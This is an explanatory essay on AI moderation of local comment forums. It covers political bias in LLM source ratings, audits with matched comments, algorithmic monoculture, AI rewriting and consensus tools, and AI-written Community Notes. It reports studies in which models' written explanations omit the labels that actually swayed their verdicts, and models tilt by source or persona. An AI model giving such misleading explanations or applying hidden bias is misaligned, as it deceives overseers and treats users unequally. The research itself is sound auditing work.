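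Ad Fontes is criticised in a University of Minnesota textbook, whose author observes that the outlets it rates as centrist generally get its highest reliability scores. A thoroughly verified report that a politician is corrupt can still strike readers as partisan. If raters give it a lower reliability score for that reason, they are penalising it for supporting one side, as most useful sources in a debate do.

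*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared expert ratings of 27 American news outlets, from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, with survey data on who trusts them. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The experts' ranking correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust and at 0.77 with Independents'. The correlation with Republicans' trust was −0.47, which was not statistically significant under the study's strict threshold but gives no sign of agreement.

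This seems to contradict the Twitter study, in which even Republicans' ratings counted against the Trump group's links. The results probably differ because the lists do. The 60 sites in the Twitter study included ones like Before It's News, which the balanced panel rated among the lowest, while the 27 outlets were ones a polling company thought worth asking the public about. People in both parties can agree that a site full of invented stories is worthless while disagreeing about well-known newspapers and broadcasters. A forum could probably refuse links to fabricated news with support from both sides, but if it ranked established outlets, the two sides would disagree about its rules too.

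Moderating by outlet ratings can produce more errors against one side even if everyone accepts the ratings. Suppose each side posts 1,000 comments with links, and 300 of one side's links and 75 of the other's go to low-rated sites. If a third of those links lead to accurate stories that support the comment, a moderator that rejects every low-rated link will wrongly reject 100 comments from one side and 25 from the other. It could avoid this by checking the linked page instead of the outlet's reputation, but that takes more work.

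### How models rate sources and arguments

A forum that asks a language model to rate sources may get ratings that favour one political side more than experts' ratings do. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for credibility scores. Experts tended to rate the left-leaning outlets in the data higher, so Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' score from the model's score before comparing left and right. Seven of the nine models, in their default settings, favoured left-leaning outlets by a statistically significant margin.

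Yang and Menczer report the tilt as test statistics, which grow with the number of outlets as well as the size of the gap, so their result doesn't show how many links the tilt would affect. The study also treats the experts as neutral. A critic who thinks experts lean left would conclude that the models lean further than the study shows. Switching to another supplier's model might not help, because the models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average and with the experts' at only 0.50.

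Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that the three open-weight models in their study look left-leaning because they agree with experts whose views are closer to Democrats'. The models agreed closely with the experts on the 27 American outlets, at 0.80 to 0.84, and only weakly with any party's supporters. However, familiar outlets make this task easy, and the models may have learned the ratings during training. One of the models, GPT-oss-120b, named one of the study's rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations.

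Many links on a local comment page would go to sites that models know little about. In Yang and Menczer's tests, larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones more often guessed. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's web address for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A model that can open the page should avoid that mistake, but who published the page may still influence its judgment of the content.

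Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered experiment (he published the plan in advance). He took six short arguments about American AI policy, German borrowing limits and Swiss nuclear energy, and submitted each under different names in separate requests, so the model could not compare them. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave an argument that appealed to national security an average strength of 0.36 out of 1 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when the same text came from College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the scores were 0.74 and 0.72.

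The gap appeared when the argument did not match what the source could be expected to say. A model that simply disliked CODEPINK would have marked it down by a similar amount both times. The gaps for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also depended on the argument, while those for GPT-4o and Jev stayed small. Loi found no general rule favouring left or right, and warns that the experiment cannot separate the effect of mismatched views from differences in how familiar or credible the sources are.

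He also argues that ignoring the source would be a mistake. If a drivers' association reported that a lower limit had reduced injuries, readers would have good reason to take it more seriously than the same report from a cycling charity, because the association had nothing to gain from it. The problem arises when a model scores the reasoning lower because it doubts that the source would really say such a thing. To keep these questions apart when applying a sourcing rule, a forum could give the model the linked text without the author's name when it checks whether the text supports the claim, and add the name only if it also wanted a judgement about reliability.

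Models' explanations are a poor guide to whether their verdicts are biased. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models that compare answers and give written reasons. Labels saying that an answer came from an expert, a human or a language model changed the models' verdicts, with experts favoured most, but the explanations almost never mentioned the label. A forum therefore learns little about its AI moderator's political bias from finding no politics in the reasons it gives. Labels also sway people, perhaps more than they sway models. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged the logic of 32 comments on news headlines, and labels attributing comments to humans or AI biased people's judgements more than models'.

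### Political instructions that leave accuracy unchanged

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how taking on a political identity affects a model's moderation. They gave six open-weight models descriptions of fictional people, had the models answer a political questionnaire in character, and kept 400 of the most extreme characters for each model. The models then judged whether posts were hate speech as those characters. The study did not test judgments about sourcing or relevance.

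Giving Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, a character to play barely changed its overall accuracy. It was right about 78.0% of 10,000 statements with no character and 78.3% on average with one. But the authoritarian right-wing characters labelled 31.5% of the statements as hate speech, while the libertarian left-wing ones labelled 36.7%. Working back from the published precision and recall figures shows how accuracy stayed nearly the same despite this difference.

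| Llama 3.1 70B playing | Accuracy | Hate speech caught | Harmless statements wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right-wing characters | 78.9% | 73.8% | about 20% |
| Libertarian left-wing characters | 77.9% | 83.5% | about 24% |

The left-wing characters caught more hate speech but also flagged more harmless statements. These two changes almost cancelled out in the accuracy score, so a forum that checked only accuracy would have seen a one-point difference.

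Civelli and colleagues tested models on 688 Reddit posts that all contained hate speech against political groups. When playing right-wing characters, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 68% of the posts attacking Republicans and 49% of those attacking Democrats. When playing left-wing characters, it recognised 56% of the posts attacking Republicans and 65% of those attacking Democrats. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, flagged more posts when playing left-wing characters, whichever group was under attack. Because every post was a violation, the test measured missed violations and could not show whether either kind of character would wrongly remove acceptable political comments.

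These characters were extreme, so the results show how far instructions can move a model, not how an ordinary model behaves. An owner could use such instructions deliberately. A forum might also cause a milder effect by accident if it describes its members to the model as progressive or conservative, though Civelli and colleagues did not test that.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published their own tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. These tests mostly score how a chatbot responds to political questions and requests written from different sides. They don't test how it enforces rules on other people's comments, so a chatbot could write equally good essays for and against a lower speed limit and still wrongly flag more comments from one side.

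### Human moderators

Human moderators may also treat viewpoints unevenly. Justin Huang of the University of Michigan and two co-authors studied comment removal in more than a hundred local Reddit communities. In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, Huang told Godfrey (2024) that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own, and that this was not limited to one side. According to Dataconomy (2024), the study covered more than 600 million comments. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62.

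That four-point gap makes the moderators look close to the people they moderate, but an average across Reddit is a poor guide to a single community. Moderators who lean in opposite directions could each remove their opponents' comments and leave the totals looking balanced. As with Twitter's suspensions, a higher removal rate counts as bias only if the comments are otherwise alike, because people who disagree with most of a forum may break its rules more often, for example because they arrive angry.

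Some removals of opposing views are intentional. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) analysed 2.8 million removed comments from 100 communities to find the kinds of comment that most communities would remove. One kind was opposing views about Donald Trump, which meant views for or against him depending on the community. A group for a politician's supporters may reasonably want to keep out arguments with opponents. But a model that learns from such a community's past removals, whether through training or precedents, will learn its political views along with its rules.

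Huang suggested that platforms give moderators clear guidelines, tell users when their comments are removed, publish removal figures and monitor moderators for political bias. The last two could apply to software with little change, but if platforms published only removal figures, people would again argue about what unequal removals mean.

### Auditing with matched comments

A forum can test for bias more directly by submitting pairs of comments that differ only in their political side and comparing the decisions. On the Mill Road page, one comment might say that injuries fell by a fifth when the next town lowered its limit, and the other that injuries rose by a fifth. Without links, both break the sourcing rule. To make versions that follow the rule, the auditor could write two mock reports that are identical except for the result, and link each comment to the report that supports it.

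The audit should run the comments through the same prompt and settings that the forum uses, in separate requests and random order, as in Loi's experiment. It should include both acceptable comments and violations. It should also cover several topics and report each separately, because Loi's results suggest that a tilt may appear with one argument and vanish with another. A model that favoured one side on traffic and the other on housing could look neutral on average.

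Small audits will miss differences that matter. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of one side's acceptable comments and 7% of the other's. Over 10,000 acceptable comments from each side, that is 200 extra mistakes against one of them. The usual formula for the number of comments needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. With rates of 7% and 5%, the answer is about 2,200 acceptable comments per side. An audit with 500 per side would reliably detect only a gap as wide as 5% against nearly 10%, so finding no significant difference in a test of that size would be weak evidence of fairness.

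Matching can reduce the number needed, because only pairs in which the model flags one twin and clears the other are informative. If it flagged both twins in 3% of pairs, only the opponent's in 4% and only the supporter's in 2%, the false positive rates would again be 7% and 5%, but about 1,200 pairs would be enough. Matching would not reduce the number if the model's mistakes on one twin were unrelated to its mistakes on the other.

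A matched audit works well for a rule that only requires a source supporting the claim, but badly for a rule against false claims, because the paired claims cannot both be true. If good evidence shows that lower limits reduce injuries, a model that rates the opposite claim as doubtful is not necessarily biased.

Matched comments also leave out differences in how real opponents and supporters write. If opponents write more like Tom and supporters more like Priya, a model that penalizes "as everybody knows" could pass the matched audit and still wrongly flag more of the opponents' real comments. To measure this, the forum needs a sample of real comments, including ones the model left up, and judges from both sides who decide whether each comment broke the rule without seeing the model's decision. Where the judges disagree along political lines, the forum should report error rates based on each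 group's judgments, since a single set of answers would hide the disagreement.

The newspaper could put its paid moderators through the same tests, which would show whether the software was less even-handed than they were. The matched audit takes little enough work to repeat on the software whenever the forum changes its model or prompt. Judging the real comments takes the most work. At 30 seconds each, 4,400 comments would take each judge nearly 37 hours, before adding the violations needed to measure what the moderator misses.

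## Whether AI moderation narrows the range of views

A moderator could make errors at the same rate for both sides of the Mill Road question and still leave the town with fewer arguments to consider, because each side might lose its unusual points and keep only a few familiar ones. AI moderation could make debate more uniform in four ways. Many forums could rely on one model and repeat its mistakes, software that suggests rewrites could make comments sound alike, facilitators could push people towards a consensus, and people who dislike the moderation could leave.

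### One model behind many forums

Suppose a resident wants the council to close Mill Road to cars and says so on five local forums. Each forum's moderator has a 10% chance of wrongly removing the comment. If the moderators decide independently, all five remove it once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If the forums use the same model and it always gives the same result, all five remove it once in ten cases.

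| Chance of wrongful removal from | Independent moderators | One mistake in ten common to all five | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any given forum | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least one forum | 41% | 39% | 10% |
| All five forums | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |

In all three cases the comment survives on an average of 4.5 forums, and someone who reads only one forum would notice no difference. The shared model makes the same number of mistakes but concentrates them on fewer views, which then disappear from the town's debate altogether. Even in the middle column, where just one in ten of each moderator's mistakes is shared by all five, a view is 1,000 times as likely to vanish everywhere as it would be with independent moderators.

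The worry that AI moderation narrows the range of views comes from research on hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. They showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for any one decision-maker using it alone.

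*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure the harm to the people being judged. The measure divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A score of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and the five forums with one shared model score 10,000. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than chance. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects. Outcomes were more uniform when developers trained only a final layer on top of the shared model than when they adjusted the whole model. Forums that share a supplier may therefore keep more variety if each adjusts the whole model using its own past decisions.

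Raghavan has since come to doubt some of the criticism. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether employers use one algorithm or many. They concede that a shared algorithm shuts more people out if employers hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but they think this misdescribes hiring because it assumes that the number of jobs can grow.

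Hedden and Raghavan's main defence of using a single algorithm assumes a limited number of places, so it would fit a box of ten featured comments better than comment removal. A forum has no fixed number of comments to publish, and a view can appear on five forums that share a model without displacing another. Their argument that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than many interacting ones does apply to comment removal. One audit of the shared model could find a missing view, and one correction could restore it on all five forums.

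### How alike the models are

Many sites, including AOL, have used the same model, Perspective, to help sort comments. Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit behind Perspective, reported that it was handling 500 million requests a day. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, and sites that used it will have to replace it. Whether this makes moderation more varied depends on how differently the replacements behave.

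In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven leading AI systems the same hate speech, and some of the systems differed a good deal in their decisions. A summary from the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania reports that the systems agreed more about statements on sexual orientation, race and gender than about those on education, class and personal interests. A comment that one site removes may therefore stay up on another that uses a different supplier.

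But systems can also agree and all be wrong. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, such as to express pride or friendship. No system reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. A forum would probably not fix this problem by switching suppliers.

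Only the systems that take their policy from a written prompt could be steered, and even with those, adding definitions of reclaimed and insulting use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The sample was small, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are no longer the strongest available.

Evidence from outside moderation suggests that more accurate models may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

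The same researchers simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, but the gap still shows that the models' judgments were far from independent.

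Differences between models are not always worth preserving either. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) retrained toxicity classifiers, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. About 30% of texts received a different decision from at least one version, including some on which human judges were unanimous. These arbitrary decisions would vary from forum to forum if each forum trained its own version, and would be the same on every forum if they all used one version.

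Communities can use the same AI model to enforce different rules. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) tested six open models on more than 50,000 posts from hundreds of servers on Mastodon, a network of separately run communities. The models checked each post against its own server's rules, and experts praised their precision and adaptability. Reddit's Rules Hub works similarly, with each community's moderators writing the rules. This protects variety only where the written rules are clear. When a rule is vague, the model has to interpret it, and is likely to do so in the same way everywhere. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described a similar problem in existing systems, which tend to flatten the differences between communities when one decision applies to all of them.

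### Suggested rewrites

If Lee uses the word "idiot" in a comment about page 9, an AI moderator could suggest a politer version that keeps his point. That would be better for the debate than deleting the comment. But if hundreds of people accept suggestions from the same model, they may begin to write in the same way.

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested AI suggestions for rewording messages in October 2022 with 1,574 people. They paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and, in half of the conversations on average, gave one person an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model. Before some of that person's messages went out, the assistant offered three alternatives, which restated the partner's point, acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, or made the wording more polite. The writer could send one of them, edit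 it or keep the original.

According to the paper, people accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, but its counts are hard to reconcile. It reports 1,798 acceptances in one place and 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, in another. The accepted versions contained more positive emotion, hedging, agreement and acknowledgement than the messages they replaced. People whose partners had the assistant rated their conversations more highly and became more willing to let opponents express their views. Participants' positions on gun policy did not change measurably.

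The researchers also grouped messages by topic, such as background checks or guns in schools, and found that the rewrites covered the same topics in the same proportions as the originals. This is reassuring, but a topic is much broader than an argument. "Armed teachers would stop shootings" and "I understand your worry, but some schools might benefit from trained staff" are on the same topic, but the second makes a weaker claim. An assistant could weaken many arguments this way without changing the distribution of topics.

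The result for tone doesn't show whether people wrote more alike. Average politeness can rise because everyone becomes somewhat politer in their own style, or because everyone adopts the same few phrases. Telling which happened requires comparing the messages with one another. Research on text that models write unaided gives some reason to expect sameness. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that different models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. A rewriting tool will probably preserve some variety because it starts from each person's own draft.

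People whose way of speaking carries part of their meaning have the most to lose from AI rewriting. If an assistant turned Ruth's comment into "I am concerned about pedestrian safety near the school", it would keep the topic and make the tone polite, but remove the car, her son and the month. Iris Marion Young's objection to norms that favour calm, general speech applies directly here. A safer tool would change only the words that break a rule, show the writer what it had changed, and make it as easy to keep the original as to accept the suggestion.

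### Writing a statement that everyone can accept

Some facilitators aim for agreement. The best-known AI example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground between people who disagree. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The questions included whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service.

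Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them, based on what that person wrote. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts. Members rank these themselves, then write private criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements and holds another simulated election, and the group votes again. The round takes about 15 minutes.

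The researchers compared these statements with ones written by participants they had trained as mediators and offered a bonus for winning. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also preferred the revised statements to the initial ones in about two-thirds of cases. A separate experiment showed that an improvement came from the criticisms rather than the extra effort.

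People's own opinions moved closer together too. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. The effect may not be specific to the machine, because opinions also converged in the rounds that a human mediator won.

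The criticisms pulled the statements towards minority views, but group members moved more often towards the majority. The researchers placed each text on a scale between the two sides of its question and estimated how much weight the statement gave to the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The initial statements gave them a weight of 0.29, in line with their numbers, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Among group members, the original majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority did so in 20% to 26%.

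Separate groups also moved in the same direction. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population discussed nine questions in small groups. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Three other questions showed weaker shifts, and opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers tested whether slanted statements explained the shifts and found no significant link. That test would detect statements that favored one side, but perhaps not a framing that made one side easier to accept.

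Convergence is not necessarily a loss, because people who hear a good reason ought to be able to change their minds, and a group can agree on a policy while still remembering the objections to it. The experiments measured positions and the weight given to each side, so they cannot show whether the number of arguments in circulation fell.

### Objections to optimizing for agreement

Critics of the Habermas Machine mostly question its goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together for themselves. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas did not want deliberation organised with consensus as its aim. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández objects that the system gives humans a secondary role. Participants exchange text with the machine and never answer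 one another.

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues more broadly that some values conflict permanently. On this view, democracy's achievement is that losers can keep their standing and reopen the question later, whereas an AI system has to optimize for something, possibly consensus.

The system's developers anticipated part of this. They wrote in the 2024 paper that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) stress that the method for combining rankings is open to inspection and that designers could change it to give minorities more influence. An earlier system from the same line of research was tested with several methods, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied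 member of the group.

Adjusting the method would address the concerns of a minority that wanted more weight in the statement, but not those of Volpe, who doubts that a discussion should aim to produce a statement. Designers would also still decide how much a minority should count, which is a political decision that a group could make for itself.

On the Mill Road page, the statement's effect depends largely on who reads it and whether they also read the comments. A fair statement might say that most residents want a lower speed limit near the school, provided the council monitors traffic in the side streets, which keeps Tom's objection as a condition. The statement can help the council find relevant comments. But if the council reads only the statement, Lee's doubts about Priya's report and Ruth's account of the accident drop out of the debate, even though nobody deleted them.

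### A bot that adds missing arguments

A facilitator can also be designed to introduce disagreement. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a bot that raises arguments a group has not mentioned. They asked 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society about the use of AI in healthcare and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. Two, five and eight minutes into a discussion, a language model compared the conversation with the list and picked a missing argument at random. The bot posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", with a short explanation, and did not ask anyone to reply.

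Two preregistered experiments involved 1,786 people in July 2024 and 2,611 in December. Groups of four or five people discussed the question in a chatroom for ten minutes. The bot was always called Alex, but the label beside its name varied. The table gives the average number of distinct arguments the human members of each group made.

| | No bot | "Alex" | "Alex (Moderator)" | "Alex (AI Participant)" | "Alex (AI Moderator)" |
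|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 14.7 | 16.2 | 16.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| December 2024 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 16.6 |

Groups made between 8% and 13% more distinct arguments when the bot was a moderator. Labelling it as AI made no statistically significant difference. The main test counted arguments per person, and the bot clearly raised that number whenever it appeared as a moderator. When it appeared as an ordinary participant, it raised the number in the July experiment but not in the December one.

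The bot put three arguments into each discussion, but groups ended with only between one and two more arguments than they would otherwise have had. Some of the increase may come from people repeating what the bot had said. In other cases, the bot's question started a new line of thought. For example, a remark about spotting rare symptoms led one group to discuss whether nurses would lose their jobs.

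The measure also favours the bot, because GPT-4o counted only arguments on the experts' list, the same list from which the bot took its suggestions. If the bot drew people's attention away from an argument that no expert had thought of, the count would not show it. GPT-4o's decisions matched those of two of the researchers in 80% of 100 sampled comments.

Despite these counts, people in groups with the bot in the December experiment rated their opportunity to take part lower under all four labels. They also felt that the discussion represented people's views less well, significantly so under three of the labels, and the July results pointed the same way. The bot did not affect how evenly people shared the talking. Vuk and colleagues suggest that it took up time in a very short discussion and sometimes raised points unrelated to what people were saying. They also note that its list left out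 fringe opinions, so people who held them may have felt even further from the discussion.

The topic may have helped, because few people had fixed opinions about AI in healthcare. Supporters of the lower limit on Mill Road might see a bot as an opponent if it kept raising objections. A newspaper could reduce that risk by building the list from residents' comments, including ones that moderators had removed, and by checking that the bot raised arguments from both sides.

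### How often software joins in

A facilitator that speaks too often can crowd out the people it is meant to help. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) compared experts in computational social science with six open language models. The experts and models decided whether a facilitator should encourage something, discourage something or stay out in short excerpts from online and spoken discussions.

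Most of the experts usually stayed out. The models stepped in much more often, especially when encouraged to, and agreed with one another more than the experts did. In 36 cases, no expert shared the models' majority view. The researchers looked closely at five of the most extreme and found people telling stories or building on one another's observations, with no quarrel to calm or decision to reach. The experts probably saw no reason to interrupt, while the models may have stepped in to offer praise.

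This matters for the range of views because Ruth's kind of comment often appears in such conversations. Praise from a moderator also signals which contributions are welcome, and if many forums use models that praise the same things, they will all send the same signal. The study did not measure how the interventions would affect a discussion, so this is only a reason to test for the effect.

In a separate task, the models had to predict when a facilitator would actually speak. Some predicted an intervention almost every time and others almost never. A small classifier trained on past discussions was more consistent than the language models, though still not very accurate. All six models were older open ones, so a forum should test its own system before assuming that it intervenes too often. It can also limit the number of messages the system posts, as Vuk and colleagues did by fixing the number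 at three.

### People who leave

Moderation can narrow a debate without removing or altering any argument if people who would have offered other views stop taking part. Wikipedia lost some edits when it prompted editors to add a source, and removals on r/ChangeMyView were associated with a few more users leaving, but neither result shows which views were lost.

Even if people on both sides of a debate leave at the same rate, rare views are the most likely to disappear. If every member of a forum has a 30% chance of leaving within a year, a view held by one person has a 30% chance of vanishing. If members leave independently, the chance falls to 9% for a view with two holders and about one in 400 for a view with five. The forum may keep the same balance between supporters and opponents of a speed limit while losing the only person who knows about the local drains. The risk is greater if the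 holders of a view leave for the same reason, such as a model that repeatedly misreads their shared dialect.

One departure can also silence other people. Vuk and colleagues draw on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often went along with a group that was plainly wrong, but much less often when even one other person dissented. They also draw on Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence, which holds that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, making the minority look even smaller. Vuk and colleagues hoped that a bot voicing missing arguments would lead quieter people to speak more. It did not, so a bot may be a poor substitute for a fellow resident who disagrees.

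Their experiments can't show whether the bot would drive people away, because participants had to contribute to be paid. On a newspaper's page, people who felt less able to take part could leave. Argyle and colleagues had a similar difficulty, since only 44% of their participants were in conversations that ran to the intended length, and people left early for many reasons.

Software might also increase participation. In research on gender equality in Afghanistan, Hadfi and colleagues (2023) found that women contributed more to online debates when a conversational agent took part (*Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*). An agent that invites quiet members to speak targets participation directly, unlike the argument-adding bot, which changed the content of the debate but not who took part.

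### Measuring the range of a debate

On this evidence, the design most likely to narrow debate is automatic removal of comments by one model with the same instructions on many forums. The best-tested way to widen debate is a moderator that adds missing arguments and then stops posting. Optional rewrites and group statements are safer if the original comments remain easy to read, because any narrowing is then limited to the summary or wording, and readers can still find what people first wrote.

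A newspaper can test whether its AI moderator narrows the range of views by using it on a random selection of threads and comparing them with the rest. Longer threads contain more arguments, so the newspaper should count the distinct arguments in equal samples, such as 50 comments drawn at random from each thread. If moderation also shortens threads, the newspaper should report the total number of arguments as well, since equal samples would hide the arguments lost in shorter threads.

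A count also treats an argument that one person mentions as equal to one that dominates the page. A measure that ecologists use for species takes account of this:

effective number of arguments = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here each p is the number of times one argument appears divided by the total for all arguments. If ten arguments appear ten times each in a thread, the effective number is 10. If one appears 91 times and the other nine once each, it is about 1.2, although both threads contain ten different arguments. A forum should report the plain count alongside this figure, since an unusual point made only once may still be the one that matters.

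The list of arguments should come from the comments themselves, including removed comments and, with the writers' permission, abandoned drafts. Judges from both sides should code the comments blind, as in an audit for political bias. Software could help code large numbers of comments if the judges check a sample of its work, but a model that misses unusual arguments when moderating may miss them again when counting.

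Finally, the newspaper should compare threads. A bot that takes its suggestions from one list could add arguments to every thread while making the threads more alike. Ten threads with 15 arguments each could contain anywhere from 15 to 150 different arguments in total. If several forums were willing to pool their records of removed comments, the same comparison would show whether a shared model was removing the same views from all of them.

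## AI-written Community Notes as a test at scale

Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, adds missing evidence to posts without removing them, just as a bot can add a missing argument to a debate without removing anyone's comments. Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write notes too. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible to ordinary users in the first three weeks of May 2026. Volunteers still decide which notes appear by rating them. Their ratings provide well over a million judgments of AI corrections by people who often disagree with one another, which tests of AI moderators usually lack.

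### How a note reaches the public

Volunteers earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes in ways that match the eventual consensus. When a volunteer thinks a post is misleading, they write a short correction, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". An algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses. A "helpful" note appears under the post for everyone, and a "not helpful" one does not. A note without a clear result is marked "needs more ratings", and ordinary users do not see it.

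X staff Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers can only choose from lists of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The longest has about 24,400, and one user's question is enough to put a post on it.

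A new AI writer must submit 50 trial notes, which software checks for dead links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, its daily limit depends on its score. X subtracts the writer's "not helpful" notes from its "helpful" ones and divides by the number of notes, leaving out those that few people have rated. A writer scoring 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one scoring 20% can submit 500, the maximum. An accurate note that raters cannot agree on still counts toward the total, so it lowers the writer's score. Developers who want a high limit therefore have a reason to steer their AI writers away from subjects that divide people.

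### The bridging algorithm

To score notes, the algorithm fits a model to the ratings that volunteers have given. Ratings count as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". In its basic form the model is

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, a constant that applies to every rating.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
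- i_n is the note's quality, meaning how well it does once the other terms have accounted for who rated it.
- f_u is the rater's position and f_n is the note's position. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

The software chooses the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings. It estimates raters' positions from who tends to agree with whom, without data on which party they support. In practice, these positions line up closely with left (negative) and right (positive), though Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, caution that they may also reflect other kinds of disagreement.

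Only a note's quality score counts towards publication. In the version X introduced in 2022, a note was labelled "helpful" if its score was 0.40 or more and "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or less, according to Bertani and colleagues. X has since added further steps, so the cut-offs may have changed.

Suppose the newspaper used this system for the Mill Road thread and 100 residents rated two notes on Tom's claim about side streets. Eighty of the residents support the lower limit and have a position of −1, and 20 oppose it and have a position of +1. The overall mean is 0.2 and everyone's leniency is 0. One note calls Tom's claim baseless, and the other links to a count of cars in the side streets.

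| | Note calling the claim baseless | Note linking to a traffic count |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who rate it helpful | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Opponents who rate it helpful | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 80% | 70% |
| Note position (f_n) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note quality (i_n) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Result with a threshold of 0.40 | Not shown | Shown |

The less popular note appears instead of the more popular one. For the note calling the claim baseless, the model must satisfy 1 = 0.2 + i_n − f_n for the supporters and 0 = 0.2 + i_n + f_n for the opponents. Adding the equations gives a quality, i_n, of 0.3. The position term accounts for the rest of the note's popularity, which the model treats as a sign that one side likes it.

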